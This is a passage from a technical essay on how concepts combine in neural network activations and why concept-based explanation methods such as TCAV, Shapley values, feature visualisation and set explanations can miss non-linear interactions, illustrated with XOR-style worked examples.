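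Other concepts need several dimensions without forming a circle. In the same encoders, ordered and continuous concepts such as size needed at most four dimensions, and often only two, while concepts with separate categories needed more. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* allows contributions from two such subspaces to add, but a single direction captures only part of each. The sum of one CAV for colour and one for shape may therefore miss part of what the network adds for a real image. Adding two values of the same concept, such as red and blue, gives another point in the colour subspace, which might represent purple or no colour at all.

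### Mixtures of landmarks

Fel and colleagues propose a larger change. In their Minkowski Representation Hypothesis, the basic elements are landmarks, which are particular points in activation space. The landmarks belong to groups, such as animals, colours and textures. Within a group, the network forms a weighted average,

α₁a₁ + α₂a₂ + …, with all α ≥ 0 and α₁ + α₂ + … = 1,

where the a's are the group's landmarks. It then adds the results from a few groups. A patch that shows a fluffy brown rabbit could be "rabbit" from the animals plus "brown" from the colours plus "fluffy" from the textures. A concept is then a point or a region, and an activation expresses the concept by being close to it.

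For concepts from different groups, the prediction is ordinary addition. Two concepts from the same group have to share a total weight of 1. Suppose that a group has landmarks a for "elephant", b for "ball" and n for "nothing", which form a triangle. A patch with both objects might have the activation (a + b)/2. The interaction term is then

(a + b)/2 − a − b + n = n − (a + b)/2,

which isn't zero. Other weights don't help, because exact additivity would require the activation a + b − n, which lies outside the triangle.

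If concepts are landmarks, the effect of steering should level off once the activation reaches the landmark, whereas it should keep growing with stronger edits if contributions are unlimited directions. Steering past the landmark should push the activation out of the region that the model normally uses. Fel and colleagues suggest that this could explain why steering with sparse autoencoders often stops improving, or gets worse, at high strengths. Under the landmark hypothesis, a joint edit that moves halfway towards each of two landmarks would be safer than one that adds both full changes.

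Their theoretical argument comes from attention, the step in which a transformer combines information from different patches. Each attention head outputs a weighted average of vectors, with positive weights that sum to 1, and the layer adds the outputs of its heads. The result has the form that the hypothesis proposes. However, these vectors depend on the image, whereas the hypothesis needs landmarks that stay the same across images. Transformers also add the attention output to the earlier activation and apply further non-linear steps, so the structure might not survive in the final embedding.

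The measurements are preliminary, and Fel and colleagues present the idea as a working hypothesis. About ten landmarks per image reproduced the patch activations at least as well as the sparse autoencoder did. The coefficients also formed blocks, as one would expect if landmarks belong to groups.

In another test, straight lines between activations moved away from the real data, while paths through neighbouring activations stayed close to it. This result is harder to interpret, because a sum of convex regions is itself convex and so contains the straight line between any two of its points. The result fits the hypothesis only if real images leave parts of the region empty, for example because only a few groups are active at once.

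Final activations alone may also not be enough to identify the groups. For example, a regular hexagon is both the sum of three line segments and the sum of two triangles. Fel and colleagues prove that such decompositions are generally not unique, and suggest using attention weights and the outputs of individual heads to narrow them down. Without that information, an experimenter might not know whether two concepts belong to the same group, and so whether to expect a sum or an average.

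The accounts make different predictions about what a network does with two concepts:

| Account | Concepts of different kinds | Concepts of the same kind |
|---|---|---|
| Additive directions | Sum | Sum, possibly with more interference |
| Points on circles | Sum, unless symmetry links the concepts | An intermediate value, or zero for opposites |
| Several dimensions per concept | Sum | Another point in the same subspace |
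| Mixtures of landmarks | Sum | Weighted average |

The four-image test from the section on pairs of objects could help distinguish additive directions from mixtures of landmarks. An experimenter would fit the weights α and β for an attribute and an object, such as "striped" and "ball", and for two objects, such as "elephant" and "ball". The theory of additive directions predicts that both weights will be 1 in both cases. The landmark theory predicts this only for the attribute and object. For two objects, it predicts that α and β will sum to 1 if both objects affect the same patches or the experimenter uses one vector for the whole image.

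Existing results for two objects mostly fall between averaging and summing, which is hard to reconcile with pure addition. Landmarks and divisive normalisation both predict responses in that range, so the results don't favour landmarks over divisive normalisation. VGG-16 also showed the effect despite having no attention heads, so attention can't be the only cause.

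## What non-linear interaction means for explanation methods

Many explanation methods give each concept one number for how much it matters to a prediction. These numbers work well if the concepts' effects on the output add together. If the concepts interact, the effect of each depends on which others are present, so a single number can be uninformative or have the wrong sign.

### How TCAV scores a concept

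Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) is the method for which Kim and colleagues introduced CAVs. Let h(f(x)) be a network's score for a class, such as "zebra", computed from the activations f(x) in some layer. If v is the CAV for "striped", rescaled to length 1, the sensitivity of the class score to stripes is

S(x) = ∇h(f(x))·v.

The gradient ∇h lists how fast the class score rises with each unit's activation, so S(x) is how fast the score rises as the activations move along v. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which S(x) is positive, however large or small it is. A score of 0.9 means a small move towards "striped" would raise the zebra score for 90% of the zebra images.

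Because random images also produce a CAV, Kim and colleagues typically train each CAV 500 times, with different random images. They keep a concept only if its mean TCAV score differs significantly from 0.5. In two widely used image classifiers, some results matched common sense, such as "red" being important for fire engines and "striped" for zebras.

### Two concepts that cancel

Suppose a layer stores the amounts c₁ and c₂ of two concepts along separate axes, and the class score is

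h = c₁ + c₂ − 2c₁c₂.

The score is 1 if exactly one concept is present and 0 if neither or both are. Logicians call this function exclusive or, or XOR. Half of the class's images contain only the first concept, (1, 0), and the other half contain only the second, (0, 1). The sensitivity to the first concept is 1 − 2c₂, and the sensitivity to the second is 1 − 2c₁:

| | Sensitivity to concept 1 | Sensitivity to concept 2 |
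|---|---|---|
| Images with only concept 1 | +1 | −1 |
| Images with only concept 2 | −1 | +1 |
| TCAV score | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Both concepts score 0.5, as would a concept with no consistent effect. The significance test would discard them, although together they fully determine the class score. Retraining the CAVs wouldn't help, because a CAV for the first concept that leans slightly towards the second still gives positive sensitivity for half of the images and negative sensitivity for the rest.

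An uneven split can be more misleading. If 70% of the images contain only the first concept, the TCAV scores are 0.7 and 0.3, and both concepts could pass the test. The second concept then seems to count against the class, although it is the only reason the other 30% of the images have a high class score.

Kim and colleagues mention that one could also take the size of the sensitivities into account. In the even split, the average sensitivity to each concept is zero, so a plain average also fails to show that the concepts matter, but the average absolute value is 1, which shows that both do. A histogram would show two separate groups of images, a sign that something else in the image determines the direction of the effect.

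Kim and colleagues also propose relative CAVs, which separate two similar concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, rather than one concept from random images. In the XOR example, the relative CAV points along (1, −1). Its sensitivity is positive for images with only the first concept and negative for images with only the second, so its TCAV score is also 0.5.

Räz (2023), in the philosophical review *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, notes that TCAV can test only for linear information in a layer. This limits both the concepts it can find and the effects it can measure. In the XOR example, no linear classifier can detect "exactly one of the two concepts". A linear classifier computes w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + b and outputs yes if the result is positive. Outputting yes for (1, 0) and (0, 1) requires w₁ + b and w₂ + b to be positive, so their sum, w₁ + w₂ + 2b, must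 be positive. Outputting no for (0, 0) and (1, 1) requires b and w₁ + w₂ + b to be at most zero, so the same sum must also be at most zero, which is a contradiction.

### Dividing the credit

Another approach is to remove a concept and measure how much the output changes. Suppose the output is h = c₁c₂ and an image contains both concepts, (1, 1). Removing either concept lowers the output from 1 to 0, so each seems responsible for all of it, and the two effects sum to 2. But adding either concept to a blank image changes nothing, which makes both look irrelevant.

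Shapley values, which come from game theory, average over these cases. A concept's Shapley value is the average change it makes to the output when the concepts are added one at a time to a blank image, taken over every possible order. In this example, each concept adds 0 if it comes first and 1 if it comes second, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2. Shapley values always sum to the total change in the output, which is 1 here.

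The interaction term is h(1, 1) − h(1, 0) − h(0, 1) + h(0, 0) = 1, but the Shapley values alone don't reveal it. For an image with both concepts, four different class scores give:

| Class score | Effect of concept 1 without concept 2 | Effect of concept 1 with concept 2 | Shapley value of each concept | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (c₁ + c₂)/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| c₁c₂ | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
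| c₁ + c₂ − c₁c₂ | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | −1 |
| c₁ + c₂ − 2c₁c₂ | 1 | −1 | 0 | −2 |

In the first row, the concepts contribute independently. In the second, the score rises only when both are present, and in the third, either one is enough. All three rows have the same Shapley values, because a concept's Shapley value is the average of its effects with and without the other concept, while the interaction is the difference between those effects.

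The last row is XOR, where each concept has a strong effect but a Shapley value of zero. Shapley values do work for the images in the TCAV example. For an image with only the first concept, that concept has a Shapley value of 1 and the absent one has a value of 0.

### What pictures of single concepts leave out

Feature visualisation has a similar limitation. An image optimised for a concept direction depends only on that direction, not on how later layers use the concept. The pictures for c₁ and c₂ would therefore stay the same across all four class scores in the table.

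A picture optimised for the class score itself is more informative, but it can mislead. The best image contains both concepts for c₁c₂ but only one for XOR. If gradient ascent on XOR starts at c₁ = 0.3 and c₂ = 0.2, both amounts rise at first. Once c₁ passes 0.5, c₂ begins to fall, and the search ends at (1, 0). A search that starts with more of the second concept ends at (0, 1).

An experimenter who saw several of these pictures might conclude that either concept is enough, as in the third row of the table. The pictures don't show that the two concepts together bring the score back to zero. Only an image containing both concepts would show this, and activation maximisation moves away from such images.

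### Maximally tense images

*Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images* (Hamblin, Saha and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to find maximally tense images, which strongly excite and strongly inhibit a unit at the same time.

Looking for the images that lower a unit's activation the most would be simpler, but it has two drawbacks. After a ReLU, a very negative value has no more effect on later layers than a slightly negative one, and the images are hard to interpret. Hamblin and colleagues showed 48 people six images that strongly activated a direction in InceptionV1, then asked them which of nine new images activated it most and which activated it least. Participants were good at finding the most activating image in all three layers tested, but they were significantly worse at finding the least activating one in the middle and late layers than in the first.

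To find tense images, Hamblin and colleagues multiply each activation in an earlier layer by the gradient of the target unit's activation with respect to it, which gives the earlier unit's attribution. They sum the positive attributions to get E⁺, and the sizes of the negative ones to get E⁻. An image with E⁺ = 5 and E⁻ = 5 is tense. A plain patch of colour with E⁺ = E⁻ = 0 isn't tense, though its attributions also sum to zero.

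This method works only if E⁺ − E⁻ closely tracks the unit's activation before the ReLU. Hamblin and colleagues tested this on 20 class scores across several networks. The correlation was nearly perfect for most layers, but much lower when they traced the scores back to the pixels or through batch normalisation, a step that rescales activations. The correlation can be perfect even when concepts don't add. For h = c₁c₂, each concept has an attribution of c₁c₂, so the total is 2c₁c₂, which is perfectly correlated with h.

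Their main example is a curve detector in InceptionV1. In some of its tense images, a curve in one place excites the unit and a curve in another inhibits it. Other images are harder to interpret because both effects come from the same place. The researchers therefore optimised two pictures for each tense image, one to match its positive attributions and one to match its negative ones. When they tested units from five layers, these pictures raised and lowered the units' activations as intended.

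They also mapped the images that most excite or inhibit a given unit. For one unit, a standard visualisation suggested that coarse patterns inhibit it. On the map, coarse patterns also appeared together with patterns that excite the unit, and its activation there was only moderate. The inhibition therefore seems to keep the unit from responding too strongly to such mixtures.

Two concepts can be in tension without interacting. Suppose a unit computes c₁ − c₂ and then applies a ReLU. Before the ReLU, the interaction term is 0 − 1 − (−1) + 0 = 0, so the concepts add exactly. After the ReLU, the activation is 1 for the first concept alone and 0 in the other three cases, so the interaction term is −1. Tense images are good places to look for interactions, but an experimenter still has to measure the interaction term after the ReLU.

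Hamblin and colleagues also trained a small network to compute six separate XOR functions. With 12 hidden units, the network used an "or" unit that excited the output and an "and" unit that inhibited it. One way to write this is

ReLU(c₁ + c₂) − 2 ReLU(c₁ + c₂ − 1).

When both concepts are present, the two terms are 2 and −2, so the attributions show the cancellation that the TCAV scores and single pictures did not show. With fewer hidden units, the network stored its features in superposition, and inputs also excited and inhibited unrelated outputs. The negative weights were then partly cancelling interference.

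The same problem seems to occur in the later layers of InceptionV1. For 20 random units per layer, the images that activated each unit most were nearly all different, but in deeper layers the images with the largest attributions were often the same for many units. Images shared by at least 15 of the 20 showed a single clear subject, such as a bird or a dog's face, so they are less likely to have contained something relevant to every unit. Hamblin and colleagues interpret this as a sign of superposition. A tense image in a late layer could therefore reflect a real conflict between two concepts, or only the removal of interference.

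### A baseball and a grey whale

Simple addition can explain some combinations that look like interactions. In an experiment from *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, researchers pasted a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, and InceptionV1's top label changed to "great white shark". With a larger baseball, it changed to "baseball". Addition can explain the shark label, even though neither a whale nor a baseball is a shark.

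But the researchers chose the baseball because of a linear analysis. They averaged similar activations and estimated how much each average contributed to each class score, again by multiplying activations by gradients. In the last layer before the classifier, the class scores are linear in the activations, so these contributions add. When the researchers compared "grey whale" with "great white shark", one pattern that favoured the shark seemed to represent both a baseball's red stitching and a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. In the last layer, this pattern contributed most to "baseball".

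Some invented scores show how addition could produce both labels. Suppose the small baseball adds 3 to the shark score and 10 to the baseball score, and the larger one adds twice as much:

| | Grey whale | Great white shark | Baseball | Top label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whale alone | 10 | 9 | 0 | Grey whale |
| With a small baseball | 10 | 12 | 10 | Great white shark |
| With a larger baseball | 10 | 15 | 20 | Baseball |

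The only non-linear step here is choosing the highest score, so an odd label does not by itself prove an interaction. An experimenter could look for one by comparing the shark scores for four images: the whale and baseball together, the whale alone, the baseball on plain sea, and the sea alone. The real interaction may not be exactly zero, because the earlier layers are non-linear and the baseball covers part of the photograph.

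The researchers tested ten patches of this kind, each on 1,000 images. The label changed to the intended class for about two in five images, or one in two when they chose the best of four corners and the best size for each image. They also tried patches of random noise, to check that the original patches weren't working only by hiding evidence for the original class. The failures don't prove interaction either, because in the invented example, a photograph with a whale score of 15 would keep its label after the small baseball was added.

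The averages can also hide interactions. In the XOR example, the first concept raises the class score when the second is absent and lowers it when the second is present. Its average contribution over an equal mix of the two kinds of image is zero, so in a map of average contributions it would appear to have no effect on the class.

### Concepts beyond a single direction

One way to go beyond TCAV is to allow a concept's boundary to be curved. A concept region is the part of activation space that a non-linear classifier assigns to the concept, and an experimenter can report what share of a class's images fall inside it. In the XOR example, a classifier could detect "exactly one concept" by checking whether c₁ + c₂ − 2c₁c₂ is above 0.5. The region would then contain all the class's images, but the experimenter would first have to think of this combination and collect examples of it. With a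 separate region for each concept, half of the images would fall inside each, much like the TCAV scores.

A non-linear classifier may also find structure that the network doesn't use. The region for "exactly one concept" would exist in this layer even if the later layers used only c₁. A region also doesn't provide a single vector that an experimenter could add to an activation.

Concept gradients keep the idea of a direction but let it vary between images. Let g(a) be a non-linear estimate of how much of a concept is present in an activation a. The method estimates how fast the class score h changes per unit of the concept:

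∇h·∇g / ‖∇g‖².

If g is linear with a weight vector of length 1, the concept gradient equals TCAV's sensitivity. If the concept lies along a curve, like orientation in the previous section, ∇g can follow the curve, unlike a fixed CAV. But in the XOR example, concept gradients give the same +1 and −1 as before. The share of positive values is still 0.5 because it mixes images in which the concept has opposite effects.

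A concept can also be represented by a subspace of several dimensions. If an experimenter puts both XOR concepts into one two-dimensional subspace, they can plot the class score across it and see that it is high at two opposite corners and low at the other two. Fitting a subspace requires more data, however. In some experiments, Kim and colleagues defined concepts with only 30 images. Any 30 activations fit exactly into 29 dimensions once their mean is subtracted, so a perfect fit with 29 dimensions would not be evidence that the subspace captures the concept. No single picture represents a subspace either, because feature visualisation could target any direction within it.

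### Interaction indices and the number of pairs

Shapley interaction indices extend Shapley values to pairs. For concepts i and j among n concepts, the index is

I(i, j) = Σ w(S) [h(S, i, j) − h(S, i) − h(S, j) + h(S)].

The sum runs over every set S of the other concepts, and the bracketed expression is the pair's interaction term when S is present. The weight is w(S) = s!(n − s − 2)!/(n − 1)!, where s is the number of concepts in S. With two concepts, the index equals the interaction term. With three, it is the average of the pair's interaction terms with and without the third concept.

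The index for pairs can miss larger combinations. For h = c₁c₂c₃, a pair has an interaction of 0 without the third concept and 1 with it, so each pair has an index of 1/2. Each concept has a Shapley value of 1/3. But for an image with all three concepts, the function

(c₁c₂ + c₁c₃ + c₂c₃)/2 − (c₁ + c₂ + c₃)/6

gives exactly the same values, although none of its terms requires all three concepts. An experimenter would need a further index for triples to tell them apart.

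The extra detail requires a lot of computation. Calculating exact indices requires the output for every subset of the concepts, which is more than a million subsets for 20 concepts, so researchers usually estimate the indices from a sample of subsets. For each subset, they also have to remove the other concepts without creating an activation unlike that of any real image.

Measuring each pair's interaction once per image, with no other concepts present, takes less compute. A list of 1,000 concepts has 499,500 pairs, so with the single concepts and the blank case, this requires 500,501 runs per image, or about eight minutes at 1,000 runs per second. Understanding the results is harder. Someone who spent ten seconds on each pair would need almost 1,400 hours, and even if no concepts interacted, testing at the usual 5% level would flag about 25,000 pairs. The same list has over 166 million triples,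 and the 32,000-entry dictionary for DINOv2 mentioned earlier has about 512 million pairs.

### Explanations by sets of concepts

Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, explain predictions with sets of concepts instead of a number for each. An abductive explanation is a set that is enough to keep the prediction when they erase all other concepts. A contrastive explanation is a set whose erasure changes the prediction. Both must be minimal, which means that no smaller set inside them would do the same. For an image with two concepts, this gives:

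| | Abductive explanations | Contrastive explanations |
|---|---|---|
| The class needs both concepts | {1, 2} | {1} and {2} |
| Either concept is enough | {1} and {2} | {1, 2} |

The sets therefore distinguish two cases that have the same Shapley values. But they describe the decision, not the score. If the score is (c₁ + c₂)/2 and the class requires a score above 0.75, the decision matches the first row, even though the score is additive. With a threshold of 0.25, it matches the second row. So an explanation with two concepts doesn't prove that they interact in the score.

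Canizales and colleagues get concept vectors from CLIP's text encoder and use linear maps to translate between CLIP's embeddings and those of the model they want to explain. They compare three ways to erase concepts. One makes the embedding perpendicular to the erased concepts' vectors. Another guarantees that no linear classifier can detect the concept afterwards, but a non-linear trace might remain, like the information that TCAV can't find in the XOR example.

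Fully checking whether a set of concepts is sufficient requires trying every combination of the remaining concepts. Canizales and colleagues reduce each check to a single run by assuming that restoring an erased concept never moves the model away from its original prediction. They report evidence for this assumption in their models.

The assumption fails for XOR. An image with both concepts scores 0, so the prediction is "not in the class". Erasing both concepts leaves this prediction unchanged, so the quick check accepts the empty set as a sufficient explanation. But restoring only one concept puts the image in the class, so the true abductive explanation contains both.

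The tests used CLIP, ResNet18 and VGG19 with vocabularies of 150 to 300 concepts. The aim was to explain behaviours, such as ResNet18's correct classifications of car photographs. A vocabulary of 300 has 45,150 sets of one or two concepts and about 2 × 10⁹⁰ sets in total, so each search was limited. One search still found, on average, more than 10,000 abductive explanations for each image of a lake that VGG19 mistook for pasture.

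For each of the four behaviours in the researchers' main results, at least one erasure method needed five or fewer explanations to cover every image. Explanations with one or two concepts typically applied to more images than longer ones, and they conclude that searching for large sets is unnecessary.

This is at best weak evidence that interactions are rare. A longer set imposes more conditions, so we would expect it to fit fewer images even if interactions were common. One of the search methods was also limited to sets of one or two concepts. Because these sets describe decisions, a short one could leave out an interaction that changes the score without changing the label.

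The concepts in an explanation can also be questionable. One of the most widely applicable explanations for CLIP's correct classification of ships combined "boat", "sausage", "wreck" and "sea". The model may rely on something that resembles the text direction for "sausage", or the "sausage" vector may represent something else. A set explanation can't be more reliable than the concept vectors and erasure method used to produce it.

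### Non-linear maps from concepts to outputs

Researchers can also build a network that first estimates a list of concepts and then computes its output from them, instead of explaining an existing network. Barbiero (2026), in *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures*, notes that the second step is a simple linear model in most such work, so the effects of the concepts on the score add exactly. A linear model is easy to read, but it can't represent XOR unless the list contains a concept for the combination.

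One of the exceptions Barbiero describes is the neural additive model. It passes each concept through its own small network and sums the results:

y = g₁(c₁) + g₂(c₂) + …

An additive map can be non-linear, because each concept's effect can be a curve that an experimenter can plot. The effect of "striped", for example, might rise quickly and then level off. But the map allows no interaction between concepts, so it can't represent XOR. If all four combinations of two concepts are equally common, the additive map that fits XOR with the lowest squared error outputs 0.5 for every image.

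A mixture of linear models can represent non-linear interaction between concepts. It averages several linear predictions, weighting each by the probability of choosing that model. XOR needs only two models, y = c₁ when the second concept is absent and y = 1 − c₁ when it is present. Each model is easy to understand, but the interaction is now in the step that chooses between them. If a large network makes that choice, much of the explanation is still missing.

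Concept embedding predictors give each concept a vector, scale it by how active the concept is, and then compute the output. The vector can vary between images, so the same amount of "striped" can have different effects in different scenes. This also makes the concept's meaning less clear, because the vector for "striped" may carry information about the rest of the scene.

Barbiero also analyses Steerling-8B, a language model designed to be interpretable. Near its output, the model keeps only the most active concepts and represents each with a vector. A linear map then computes the word scores from these vectors plus a residual, which contains whatever the concepts leave out. If the selected concepts and the residual are fixed, the concepts' contributions to the scores add exactly. But concepts can still interact, because one can displace another from the selection. The earlier layers that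 determine which concepts are active are also non-linear.

### Whether a list of features can explain a model

Some researchers hope to understand a model by listing all its features, perhaps with a sparse autoencoder, and checking what each one represents. Critics object that this can't explain a model whose features interact. The table of four class scores gives the simplest support for this objection. All four models have the same two features, but one responds only when both are present, another when at least one is present, and another when exactly one is present. A safety reviewer who tested each feature alone could miss a behaviour that requires both.

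A list of concepts can account for an interaction if it includes the combination as a separate feature. With c₃ = c₁c₂, the XOR score becomes c₁ + c₂ − 2c₃, which is a weighted sum. Any function of concepts that are either present or absent can be written this way, but the sum may need a term for every subset of the concepts, which is over a million terms for 20 concepts. The sum also doesn't explain how the network computes c₃, which may be what the experimenter wanted to know.

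Another reply is that interactions may be few. An image usually contains only a small fraction of the listed concepts. Ten active concepts form 45 pairs, which an experimenter could test individually. They could also test a random sample of all pairs to estimate how common interactions are. If 5% of all pairs interact, a sample of 1,000 would usually give an estimate within about 1.4 percentage points of the true rate. Rare interactions are harder to find. If only 100 of the 499,500 pairs interact, the sample would contain 0.2 of them on average, and a pair it missed could still matter a great deal.

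Whether interactions follow a rule matters more than how many there are, because a formula would be much more useful than a long list of exceptions, even if the list covered fewer pairs. If a network roughly averages its responses to objects, as VGG-16 seems to, almost every pair of objects interacts, but one formula could describe all the interactions. CLIP's object vectors are a harder case, because Uselis and colleagues found no simple rule that builds them from colours and shapes.

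It's also possible that concepts add in one layer and interact only in later ones. In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, sand and water are separate patterns in a middle layer of InceptionV1, and both support the class "sandbar". In a later layer, they seem to merge into one. Researchers could then study the two stages separately, listing the features in the middle layer and explaining how the next layers combine them.

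The merged picture doesn't prove that this happens. Units in later layers respond to larger parts of the image, so the activation at one position could simply include sand and water side by side. Applying the four-image test to the later layer could check this.

An experimenter can trace an interaction forward one step at a time. In a network like InceptionV1, units mostly compute weighted sums before their ReLUs, so many interactions should first appear when a ReLU cuts off a negative value. Each step is therefore simpler to describe than the whole network, but the description also has to explain the negative weights. In early layers, tense images can help explain them. In late layers, where many of the same images seem to excite and inhibit unrelated units, it would be harder to tell which weights combine concepts and which only remove interference.
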